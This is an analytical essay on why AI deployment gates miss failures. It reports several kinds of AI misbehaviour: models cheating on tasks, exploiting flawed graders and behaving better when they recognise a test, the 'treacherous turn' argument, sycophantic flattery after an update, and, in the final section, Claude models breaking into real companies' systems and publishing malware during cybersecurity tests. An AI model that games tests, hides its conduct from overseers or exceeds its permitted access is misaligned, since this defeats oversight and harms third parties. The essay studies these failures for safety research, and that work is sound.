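| What changes | Example | Would rerunning the original test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A chatbot tested on office workers' questions gets many more from schoolchildren when term starts | No, because the test contains only the old kind of question |
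| The correct response | A regulator lowers the safe dose of a drug, and an AI that renews prescriptions keeps approving the old dose | No, and the old answer key would mark the outdated dose as right |
| The system | A developer adds a line to a chatbot's instructions | Yes, if the test runs on the live system and covers the behavior that changed |
| The people who supervise or rely on it | A programmer who read every change an agent proposed in the first week approves them unread by the tenth | No, because the test leaves the programmer out |
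| The world, as the system alters it | A navigation app sends drivers down a quiet road until it is no longer quiet | No, if the test uses data from before release |

### Systems that change their surroundings

The navigation app is an example of what machine-learning researchers have called performative prediction since 2020. People act on a model's predictions, and their actions change the data its developer later uses to judge it. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the subject, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that an influential economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself.

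Suppose an app predicts that a trip on a ring road will take T minutes. Drivers avoid the road when the prediction is high, so the trip takes 40 − 0.5T minutes. If the app predicts 20 minutes, drivers crowd onto the road and the trip takes 30. The developer retrains the app on that result, so it predicts 30, fewer drivers come, and the trip takes 25. In the next two rounds the trip takes 27.5 and then 26.25 minutes, and the prediction eventually settles at about 26.7, where it matches the outcome it causes. Researchers call such a prediction performatively stable.

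Retraining reaches a stable prediction only if people respond weakly enough to the predictions. If an app predicts a trip of T minutes and people's response makes the trip take 70 − 1.5T minutes, a prediction of 28 would be stable. But an app that starts at 30 predicts 25 after retraining, then 32.5, then 21.25, and its error grows by half each time.

Predictions can also be stable when the outcome is bad. If a video site recommends mostly cooking videos to someone who watched a few, that person may end up watching little else. The site's predictions then become more accurate because its recommendations have narrowed the viewer's habits.

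The early stages of a deployment can't reveal much of the change that the system itself will cause. In shadow mode nobody acts on the predictions, and a pilot that reaches 1 percent of drivers barely changes the traffic.

### Updates, prompts and servers

Developers often change the system after release by retraining the model, editing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gets with every conversation), or altering the servers that run it.

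OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The update did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, including most of the behavioral ones. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions.

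OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday, its staff could see that the model was behaving badly, and they changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test had the same weakness as the training, since both rewarded answers that users liked at the time.

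The GPT-4o fault came from one update, but small updates can also add up. If a developer compares each version only with the one before, a series of acceptable changes can produce a model that would have failed the original gate.

A service can also get worse while its model stays the same. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, describes three infrastructure faults that affected Anthropic's Claude models that summer:

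- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8 percent of requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31.
- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.
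- In late August, Anthropic rewrote the code that picks each next word, which exposed a compiler bug. The software sometimes discarded the most probable word. A workaround from the previous December had been hiding the bug.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to the postmortem quoted by Willison (2025). Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to identify the problems.

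The routing fault was also hard to detect by sampling, because a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. If an evaluation sends 1,000 requests in ten long sessions, and each session has a 0.8 percent chance of reaching a wrong server, there is a 92 percent chance that it will miss the fault. With 1,000 independent requests, it would almost certainly hit the fault at least once.

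Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who objected that the company was relying on evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which check small pieces of code. His objection is reasonable for the compiler bug, which was a mistake in arithmetic, but a unit test on one server wouldn't have found requests going to the wrong server.

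Claude got worse again in the spring of 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers.
- On March 26, it released code meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had made earlier choices.
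- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of the model's messages.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The prompt line caused no measured loss in several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3 percent drop. Users had begun complaining in early March, but Anthropic found their complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

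### Long conversations and long runs

A model's behavior can also change within a single session, because its answers depend on everything that came before. When the history gets too long for the model, the agent software usually has the model write a summary and continue from that, which developers call compaction. Any rule the summary leaves out is lost unless it is also stored somewhere else.

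Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how many rules summaries leave out in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, using programming tasks long enough to need many summaries. The instructions contained three rules against cheating, such as staying off the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Part of that rise may come from a change in the mix of models, since the models that summarized most often also seem to have dropped the most rules.

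The failures were hard to predict from the agents' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether they compacted their context often or rarely, because they could reread their own files to see what they had built. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6 percent of users' requirements about what to build, but 37 percent of their instructions about what to leave alone.

The cheating that Salle and colleagues saw began before the first summary, so losing the rules doesn't explain it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that losing a rule changes behavior. Chen gave seven models standing rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break the rules. No model did so while it could see the rule. After the session had been summarized once, the models broke the rules 30 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent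 when they had never received a rule. In a sample of 81 summarized sessions, the models broke none of the 18 rules that stayed in the summary and 40 percent of the 63 that didn't.

Chen forced the summaries to be very short, which makes the problem worse. He also found that repeating the rule after each summary brought violations back to zero.

A model can become less likely to follow a rule as a conversation goes on, even when the rule is still in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models formatting rules and then had them investigate a simulated software failure. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 percent of the time at turn 5 and 33 percent at turn 16. It included a required incident number every time, so a monitor that checked only for required items would have missed the decline.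 Of the four models that Gamage tracked rule by rule, one, Gemma 4 31B, showed almost no decline. Nobody has shown that bans on dangerous actions lose their effect at the same rate as bans on bullet points.

The evidence for a steady decline is mixed. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on the history of a long coding session. Seventeen became noticeably less like a standard assistant, for instance by claiming to have a favorite programming language. But the change appeared by the earliest point measured and didn't keep growing. The study found the same early onset across 57 real sessions.

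*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behavior such as flattery and encouraging emotional dependence, and found more violations in multi-turn conversations than in single replies. This is weak evidence of decline, because the study selected conversations in which ChatGPT had started well and then broken a rule.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated investment fund while messages pressed them to abandon its goal. The newer models hardly drifted from the goal over 30 steps, but many did when they took over from an older model that had already drifted. A developer who tests an agent only from a clean start would miss this failure.

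### Supervisors who check less

Supervisors may watch less closely as they come to trust a system. In Claude Code, users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. New users turn on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share passes 40 percent by a user's 750th session, and that users approve 93 percent of the requests they do see.

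These figures come from Anthropic and don't measure attention directly. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. The experienced users may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their time. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

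An approval rate can be high because a careful supervisor is overseeing a good agent, or because nobody is checking the agent at all. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in every 1,000 requests. A supervisor who catches 90 percent of the harmful actions, and rejects no harmless ones, approves 99.91 percent of requests. If the supervisor later catches only half, five times as many harmful actions get through, but the approval rate rises only to 99.95 percent, a change too small to notice.

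A developer can measure a supervisor's attention by planting harmful requests that the system will not carry out and counting how many the supervisor stops. Airports test X-ray screeners this way by inserting fake images of weapons into scans of real bags.

### Detecting a slow rise

If a service normally has 2 incidents a day and the rate rises to 3, daily counts alone don't make the change obvious. With independent incidents, about a third of days have 3 or more even at the old rate. A cumulative-sum chart solves this by adding up small excesses over many days:

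S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of incidents on day t, and k, which is 2.5 in this case, is usually about halfway between the normal rate and the rate the developer wants to detect. The total, S_t, goes up on days with more than k incidents and down on other days, but never below zero. Daily counts of 3, 2, 4 and 1 would give totals of 0.5, 0, 1.5 and 0. The chart raises an alarm when S_t passes a limit h.

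At the normal rate, the total tends to fall by half a point a day, so it usually stays near zero. If the rate rises to 3, the total gains half a point a day on average and passes h = 5 after about 10 days. A lower h gives a faster alarm and more false ones:

| h | Average delay after the rate rises to 3 | Average time between false alarms at the normal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 days | 2 weeks |
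| 5 | About 10 days | 80 days |
| 10 | 19 days | Over 2 years |

Lowering h from 5 to 2 detects each rise in the rate less than a week sooner, but it increases false alarms from 4 or 5 a year to about 26. Engineers who have investigated a dozen false alarms may not take the next one seriously. Increases in rarer incidents take longer to detect. If the rate goes from 2 a month to 3 a month, a chart with h = 5 takes about ten months to detect the change.

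The chart responds even more slowly when the rate rises gradually, because the total doesn't build steadily until the rate passes k. A rate that rises by 0.1 a month takes five months to get from 2 to 2.5. If the developer recalculates the normal rate every month, the chart may never respond, since each month is only slightly worse than the last. The normal rate should therefore come from the period when the system passed its gate.

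In practice, the normal rate isn't constant. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied OpenAI's GPT-5-series models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They found that the median variation in misbehavior rates was greater within one deployment than between successive models, but they caution that changes to the system prompt and other adjustments during each deployment confound the comparison. Whatever the cause, a chart designed for a constant rate will give more false alarms than the table indicates.

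The chart also includes only incidents that someone records. Many users liked GPT-4o's flattery, so they had no reason to report it. And if supervisors stop noticing mistakes, the count falls, which looks like an improvement.

### Why short trials miss slow harm

A trial can't reveal harm that takes longer to develop than the trial lasts, however many people take part. Suppose a companion chatbot leads some users to withdraw from their friends after about four months. A two-week trial with a million users would total more than 38,000 years of use, but no user would reach the fourth month.

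A longer trial is expensive, especially when the harm also has other causes. Suppose 1 percent of people develop a serious problem in any six months, and using the chatbot raises that to 1.2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a developer would have to spend six months following about 43,000 people who use the chatbot and another 43,000 who don't. About 86 people in the first group would develop the problem because of the chatbot. That is serious harm, but releasing the same chatbot to 100 million people without a trial would harm about 200,000 in six months.

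A trial also delays the system for everyone who would benefit from it, and the developer has to leave the system unchanged until the trial ends. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it would have replaced any one version before a six-month trial of that version ended. A developer could test an old version while selling a new one, but would then have to argue that the results still apply to the new one.

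A longer trial also helps only if the developer measures the right thing. After its 2026 faults, Anthropic promised "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before its full release. But the prompt line that made Claude Code worse had already spent several weeks in testing, and Anthropic found the problem only when it ran a broader set of evaluations.

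## Systems that recognize a test

A longer or broader trial helps only if the system behaves during the trial as it will afterward. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars that ran cleanly only in tests. Software in the cars, of a type regulators call a defeat device, detected an official emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and kept the pollution controls fully on until the test ended. On the road, the software cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide.

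The defeat device followed a rule that engineers had deliberately written, so it needed no intelligence to recognize the test. Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by mounting instruments on cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a capable AI could arrive at the same behavior without being programmed to. Suppose an AI has aims that conflict with its developers', and understands that they will retrain it or shut it down if they find out. Its best plan is to behave well until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom called the later change in behavior a "treacherous turn". He imagined years in which driverless trucks and similar machines have fewer accidents as they get smarter, so people come to treat intelligence itself as a sign of safety.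 The machines' safety record would be accurate, but it would cover only systems that couldn't plan around a test.

The argument requires an AI that has lasting aims of its own, understands its situation, can plan, and would gain more freedom later by behaving well now. Nobody has shown that a released language model meets all of these conditions. A model could also behave differently in tests without planning to, because developers train models on graded tasks and a model may pick up habits that appear only when a task looks graded. In either case, its test scores would overstate how well it behaves outside tests.

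### Why further stages may not help

Suppose that 90 percent of candidate systems are sound and pass every stage. Another 5 percent have an ordinary defect, which gets past each stage half the time. The remaining 5 percent recognize every test and always pass, but would behave badly in unsupervised use. Among the candidates that are still in the running, the shares change like this:

| Stages passed | Sound | Ordinary defect | Recognizes tests |
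|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 0.005% | 5.3% |

After three stages, one in eight of the candidates with the ordinary defect remains, so they make up 0.00625/(0.9 + 0.00625 + 0.05), or about 0.7 percent, of the remaining candidates. The share of systems that recognize tests rises slightly because other candidates have dropped out, and they now make up almost nine-tenths of the remaining unsound systems. A pass is evidence of soundness only if a sound system is more likely to pass than an unsound one, but systems that recognize tests always pass, as sound systems do.

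Stages still filter these systems out slowly when they recognize tests imperfectly. If they recognize 90 percent of tests and fail half of the rest, they pass each stage 95 percent of the time. Bringing their share down to 0.7 percent would then take about 42 stages. This estimate assumes that a system that recognizes one stage is no more likely to recognize the next, which is optimistic when the same team builds both.

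In practice, deployment stages also differ in kind, and moving from artificial tests to real use can expose some systems that recognize a test. Volkswagen's software distinguished laboratory tests from ordinary driving, so measuring a car's emissions on the road exposed it. A language model that distinguishes artificial tests from real use would likewise start to misbehave during internal use or a small release, when staff might notice before it did much harm. But Bostrom's AI behaves well as long as people can stop it, and they still can at every stage before full autonomy, so it would pass them all.

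### Recognizing a test and acting on it

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" for four things that a model can have in almost any combination:

| What the model does | How researchers measure it | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Tells tests from real use | Show it transcripts and ask which are tests | It may go by format, such as multiple-choice questions |
| Represents the difference internally | Look for a pattern in its internal activity that separates the two | The pattern may have no effect on its behavior |
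| Says that it may be in a test | Search its answers and written reasoning | It may recognize a test without mentioning it |
| Acts differently because of it | Change only the signs of a test and compare its behavior | The change may have side effects |

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark for telling tests from real use. It contains 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and models rate how likely each transcript is to be a test. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and humans scored 0.92.

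Smaller open models do worse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on 500 chat conversations of the same kind. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. A model ten times larger scored only about 0.07 higher. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family.

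Much of this apparent recognition was sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues also used a dataset that includes exam-style prompts from real use and casual prompts from tests, so that models could no longer identify tests by format alone. The best score fell to 0.622. The instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing, because it labeled almost anything in benchmark format a test. These models have at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the result may not hold for the leading models. Still, it is a good reason to distrust recognition scores that don't control for format.

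Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied the internal activity of six open models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The prompts in each pair set the same task, but one presents it as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an evaluator. The average difference in a model's internal activity between the two framings gives a direction, and a detector called a probe measures how far any new prompt lies along it. In every model, the probe at the best layer scored above 0.7 at distinguishing honesty-benchmark questions from real ChatGPT conversations. Those two sets also differ in topic, style and length, which could account for part of the score.

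The models rarely mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues sampled 3,000 answers from each model on the honesty benchmark, and another model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of them. The probe's reading gave almost no indication of which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, and was about as weakly linked to mentions as a random direction. Models may usually not say when they recognize a test, or the probe may measure something other than recognition. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right, but in either case a developer who counts only mentions could miss many instances of recognition.

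Nayan and colleagues found a similar lack of connection across their eight experiments. Of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness, only one was statistically significant. A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### What developers have reported

Developers publish a technical report called a system card with each major model, and these cards now regularly discuss test recognition. According to *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the model as far better able to perceive its situation. In one exchange, the model told testers that it would prefer honesty about what was happening. Heidari and colleagues note that Google and OpenAI have also reported test recognition in their models.

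Anthropic used to run three families of extreme scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish the full results because the model had often said that it recognized these scenarios as tests. Anthropic expected that the model had recognized many others without saying so.

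An outside evaluator had the same problem in 2026. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic card about preliminary tests by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behavior in AI. Apollo found no serious misalignment but didn't treat that result as evidence, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

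The figures have since risen, though they come from different measurements. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. For later models, Anthropic has an investigator examine each audit transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links recognition of a test to a definite choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for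 Opus 5, all earlier models.

The 43 percent figure is hard to interpret. It comes from audits, which use provocative situations, so it isn't a rate for ordinary use. The choice might be a refusal, a lie, or just a sentence saying that the situation looks artificial. As cheema complains, Anthropic doesn't report whether recognizing a test makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

OpenAI tracks a related behavior it calls metagaming, in which a model considers in its written reasoning how its work will be graded or rewarded. A September correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that a lack of observed failures in the alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

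### Suppressing the signal

Researchers can check whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by removing that recognition and running the same test again. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes doing this by editing the model's written reasoning. When researchers deleted mentions of a test, covert behavior, such as secretly breaking a rule, increased. When they inserted test-aware reasoning that the model had written elsewhere, covert behavior decreased. Because the effect appears in both directions, it is unlikely to be a side effect of the editing. But neither change was total, so recognition was only part of what kept the models from acting covertly.

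In the card that Ivanov quotes, Anthropic's researchers instead altered the model's internal activity. They found an internal direction that separates tests from ordinary conversations and inhibited it during their audits. The model mentioned tests less often, and its misaligned behavior increased moderately. So some of its good behavior in the ordinary audit depended on recognizing that it was being tested.

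Such interventions can also damage a model. When Heidari and colleagues pushed along their test direction, one of the models returned empty answers at some settings. An impaired model might break rules only because it can no longer process them properly. A fair experiment therefore includes equally strong pushes in random directions. Nayan and colleagues did this and found that the test direction changed the model's behavior on three tasks, while the random directions did not.

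Hua and colleagues trained a model to add a particular kind of label to its computer code in tests and leave it out in real use, so they knew in advance how it should behave in deployment. Suppressing the test signal made the model write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained an obvious sign of a test. This is encouraging evidence that the method can reveal behavior that a test would otherwise hide. However, the researchers had trained this habit into the model themselves, and a habit that a model develops on its own may be harder to reveal.

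### How much recognition changes behavior

Some developers and researchers think that recognizing a test has little effect on a model's behavior. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model mentioned tests much more often than earlier models did, and its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Even so, the company had seen "only modest behavioral effects". Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) take the same view in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*.

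Recognizing a possible test can also be part of useful caution. If a stranger asks for the password to a company's payroll system, a good model will treat the request as a possible trick, whether it comes from a criminal or a tester. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model mentioned tests about 30 percent more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more frequent refusals and new ways of phrasing them. A model that refuses a request because it looks like a trap will probably also refuse it in real use if it looks equally suspicious there.

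The experiments on small models also don't support a simple rule that models behave better in tests. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests and varied the framing. The models complied 18 percent of the time with no framing, 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 percent when told that the situation was real. If these models had been behaving well only for the grader, telling them that the situation was real should have raised compliance. Perhaps both statements just made the request seem more serious.

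The reassuring findings are mostly averages, and an average can hide the cases that a safety gate is meant to catch. Suppose a test suite has 1,000 scenarios, ten of them high-stakes. A model behaves well in every scenario when it recognizes the test, but sabotages three of the high-stakes ones when it doesn't. Suppressing that recognition would raise the overall rate of misbehavior from 0 to only 0.3 percent, but the rate in high-stakes scenarios would rise from 0 to 30 percent.

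Recognition also seems to be concentrated in those situations. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Mythos Preview's recognition of tests rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with a lot of autonomy and discovering unethical conduct. Good test behavior in these scenarios would be the most reassuring if it could be trusted. OpenAI accepts that recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and expects greater situational awareness to create new risks in future models.

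*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in an environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

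Fable 5.2 also cheated only about 10 percent of the time across a wider benchmark of such traps, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 did exploit the flaws. The author, peralice, has the impression that the two models lie and exploit weak graders about equally often. If so, a gate made of recognizable traps would show Fable 5.2 cheating a third as often as Opus 5.5, even though the two are about equally honest in ordinary work. The study took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it is direct evidence of a large effect in one of the strongest current models, and averages from older or smaller models can't rule out such an effect.

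The claim of modest effects is probably right for most conversations, but it isn't enough to clear a model for work in which a single bad action could be disastrous. A developer who wants to rely on the claim for such work should publish the effect separately for the high-stakes scenarios.

### More realistic tests

If models behave differently when they recognize a test, evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognize. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tried this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. In these tests, a second model plays the human user and invents the results of the assistant's tool calls. On its own, the second model often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously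 fake output, so the team rebuilt the setting to match Claude Code as closely as they could.

The researchers then separated two reasons a model might recognize a test. The environment might look fake, or the task might be one that people rarely give a model outside a test. They took records of their own staff's real work with Claude Code, summarized the tasks, and ran the same tasks again in the simulated setting. Any remaining difference between the real and simulated versions had to come from the environment.

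Three Claude models compared pairs of transcripts and picked the one more likely to be a test. On ordinary tasks, two did worse than chance and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time, so the simulated environment was quite convincing. But all three models identified the sabotage scenarios as tests. In their written reasoning, they often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject matter, which better simulated tools would not change.

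| Model | Mentioned a possible test, without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

These rates depend heavily on the test. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, another talk published by FAR.AI, the figure for Sonnet 4.5 is between 54 and 80 percent. The UK team never saw GPT-5 mention a test, but they couldn't see its private reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't recognize one.

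Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but all those the team checked by hand were false alarms. They concede that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't get caught. Making the test more realistic has made its routine part much more trustworthy but has helped less with the high-stakes part.

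The team argues that recognition caused by the task may be harmless if the model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use. This reasonable claim needs checking against real high-stakes work, whereas the institute's records of real use contained ordinary coding. Deployment simulation avoids some of the problem by starting from real conversations, but it covers only situations that users have already brought to a model.

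Testers can also overestimate how realistic a test is. The model that runs the UK institute's scenarios can rewind a conversation when the model being tested mentions a test, then try a different approach. Souly and colleagues point out that this may produce a conversation in which the tested model still recognizes the test but doesn't mention it. Suppose a model recognizes 50 of 100 tests and mentions it in 25 of them. If the testers discard those 25, none of the remaining 75 will contain a mention, but the model will have recognized a third of them.

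### Measuring and reducing recognition

Internal measurement is the main way to detect recognition that a model doesn't mention. In the last example, a perfect probe would flag the 25 silent cases, and the testers could set those results aside. Current probes are much less reliable. Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts until models could no longer identify the tests, yet probes still separated the tests from the other prompts with scores above 0.98. A probe can therefore detect a difference that the model doesn't use, so a gate that discarded every flagged result might discard many good ones.

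A better use of internal measurement is to run each important test twice, once normally and once with the signal suppressed, and compare the behavior. This measures the effect that cheema found missing from Anthropic's card. If bad behavior increases, after controls for damage to the model, that is a strong reason not to proceed. If it doesn't increase, that is weaker evidence in favor of proceeding, because the researchers may have suppressed only part of the signal. Even a thousand clean runs with the signal suppressed are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. Outside evaluators can run this comparison only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals, which Ivanov guesses Apollo didn't have.

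Developers can also train models to behave well whether or not they recognize a test. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may point out a suspected test but should act as if the consequences may be real. Such training is hard to judge from test results. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a training method reduced scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended goals, by a factor of 30 in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but the models' situational awareness rose during the training. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the tests it doesn't recognize and in none of those it does. If training raises the share it recognizes from 20 to 90 percent, measured misbehavior falls from 8 percent to 1 percent, even though the model is as likely as before to misbehave when it thinks a situation is real. Some of the thirtyfold reduction may have come from the models recognizing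 more of the tests.

Another proposal, from Cam (2026) in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, is to filter descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods out of the text that models learn from. This should help prevent a model from recognizing a particular benchmark because it has read about it. It would do little about scenarios that stand out because they are extreme, and Cam acknowledges that the case for filtering still rests largely on intuition and conceptual argument.

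*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) considers a model that always behaves well unless it has positive evidence of being in real use, which is close to Bostrom's case. More realistic tests wouldn't expose such a model, because it would behave well in any situation that might be a test. The paper suggests making real use resemble a test instead, so that the model never becomes confident enough to act on its own aims.

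The proposal might restrain a patient, scheming model, if one exists. It relies on models being more careful when they suspect a test, but some become less careful. During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems after discounting evidence that those systems were real.

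## Models that took the real world for a simulation

Claude models broke into real companies' systems in 2026 while taking cybersecurity tests. Two of the four models involved repeatedly called the real internet a simulation, which is the reverse of recognizing a test. A model that makes this mistake can do real damage while describing it as harmless. The mistake also makes a gate's results harder to judge, because the developer can dismiss the same behavior in an actual test as play.

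### The four incidents

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions set no limits on where the models could search and told them they had no internet access. But they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that built the environments. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in a longer report on September 9.

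| Model | Why it looked elsewhere | What it did | How it described the targets | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Entered an outside system and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It couldn't find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Took user data and, in one run, deleted an account | A real company that was part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
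| Claude Mythos 5 | It wanted an indirect way into its target | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | A simulation | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Entered another company's systems | A replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company | It stopped by itself |

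The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, which is normal when measuring what a model can do. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new software to check it.

Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. It missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude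 review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

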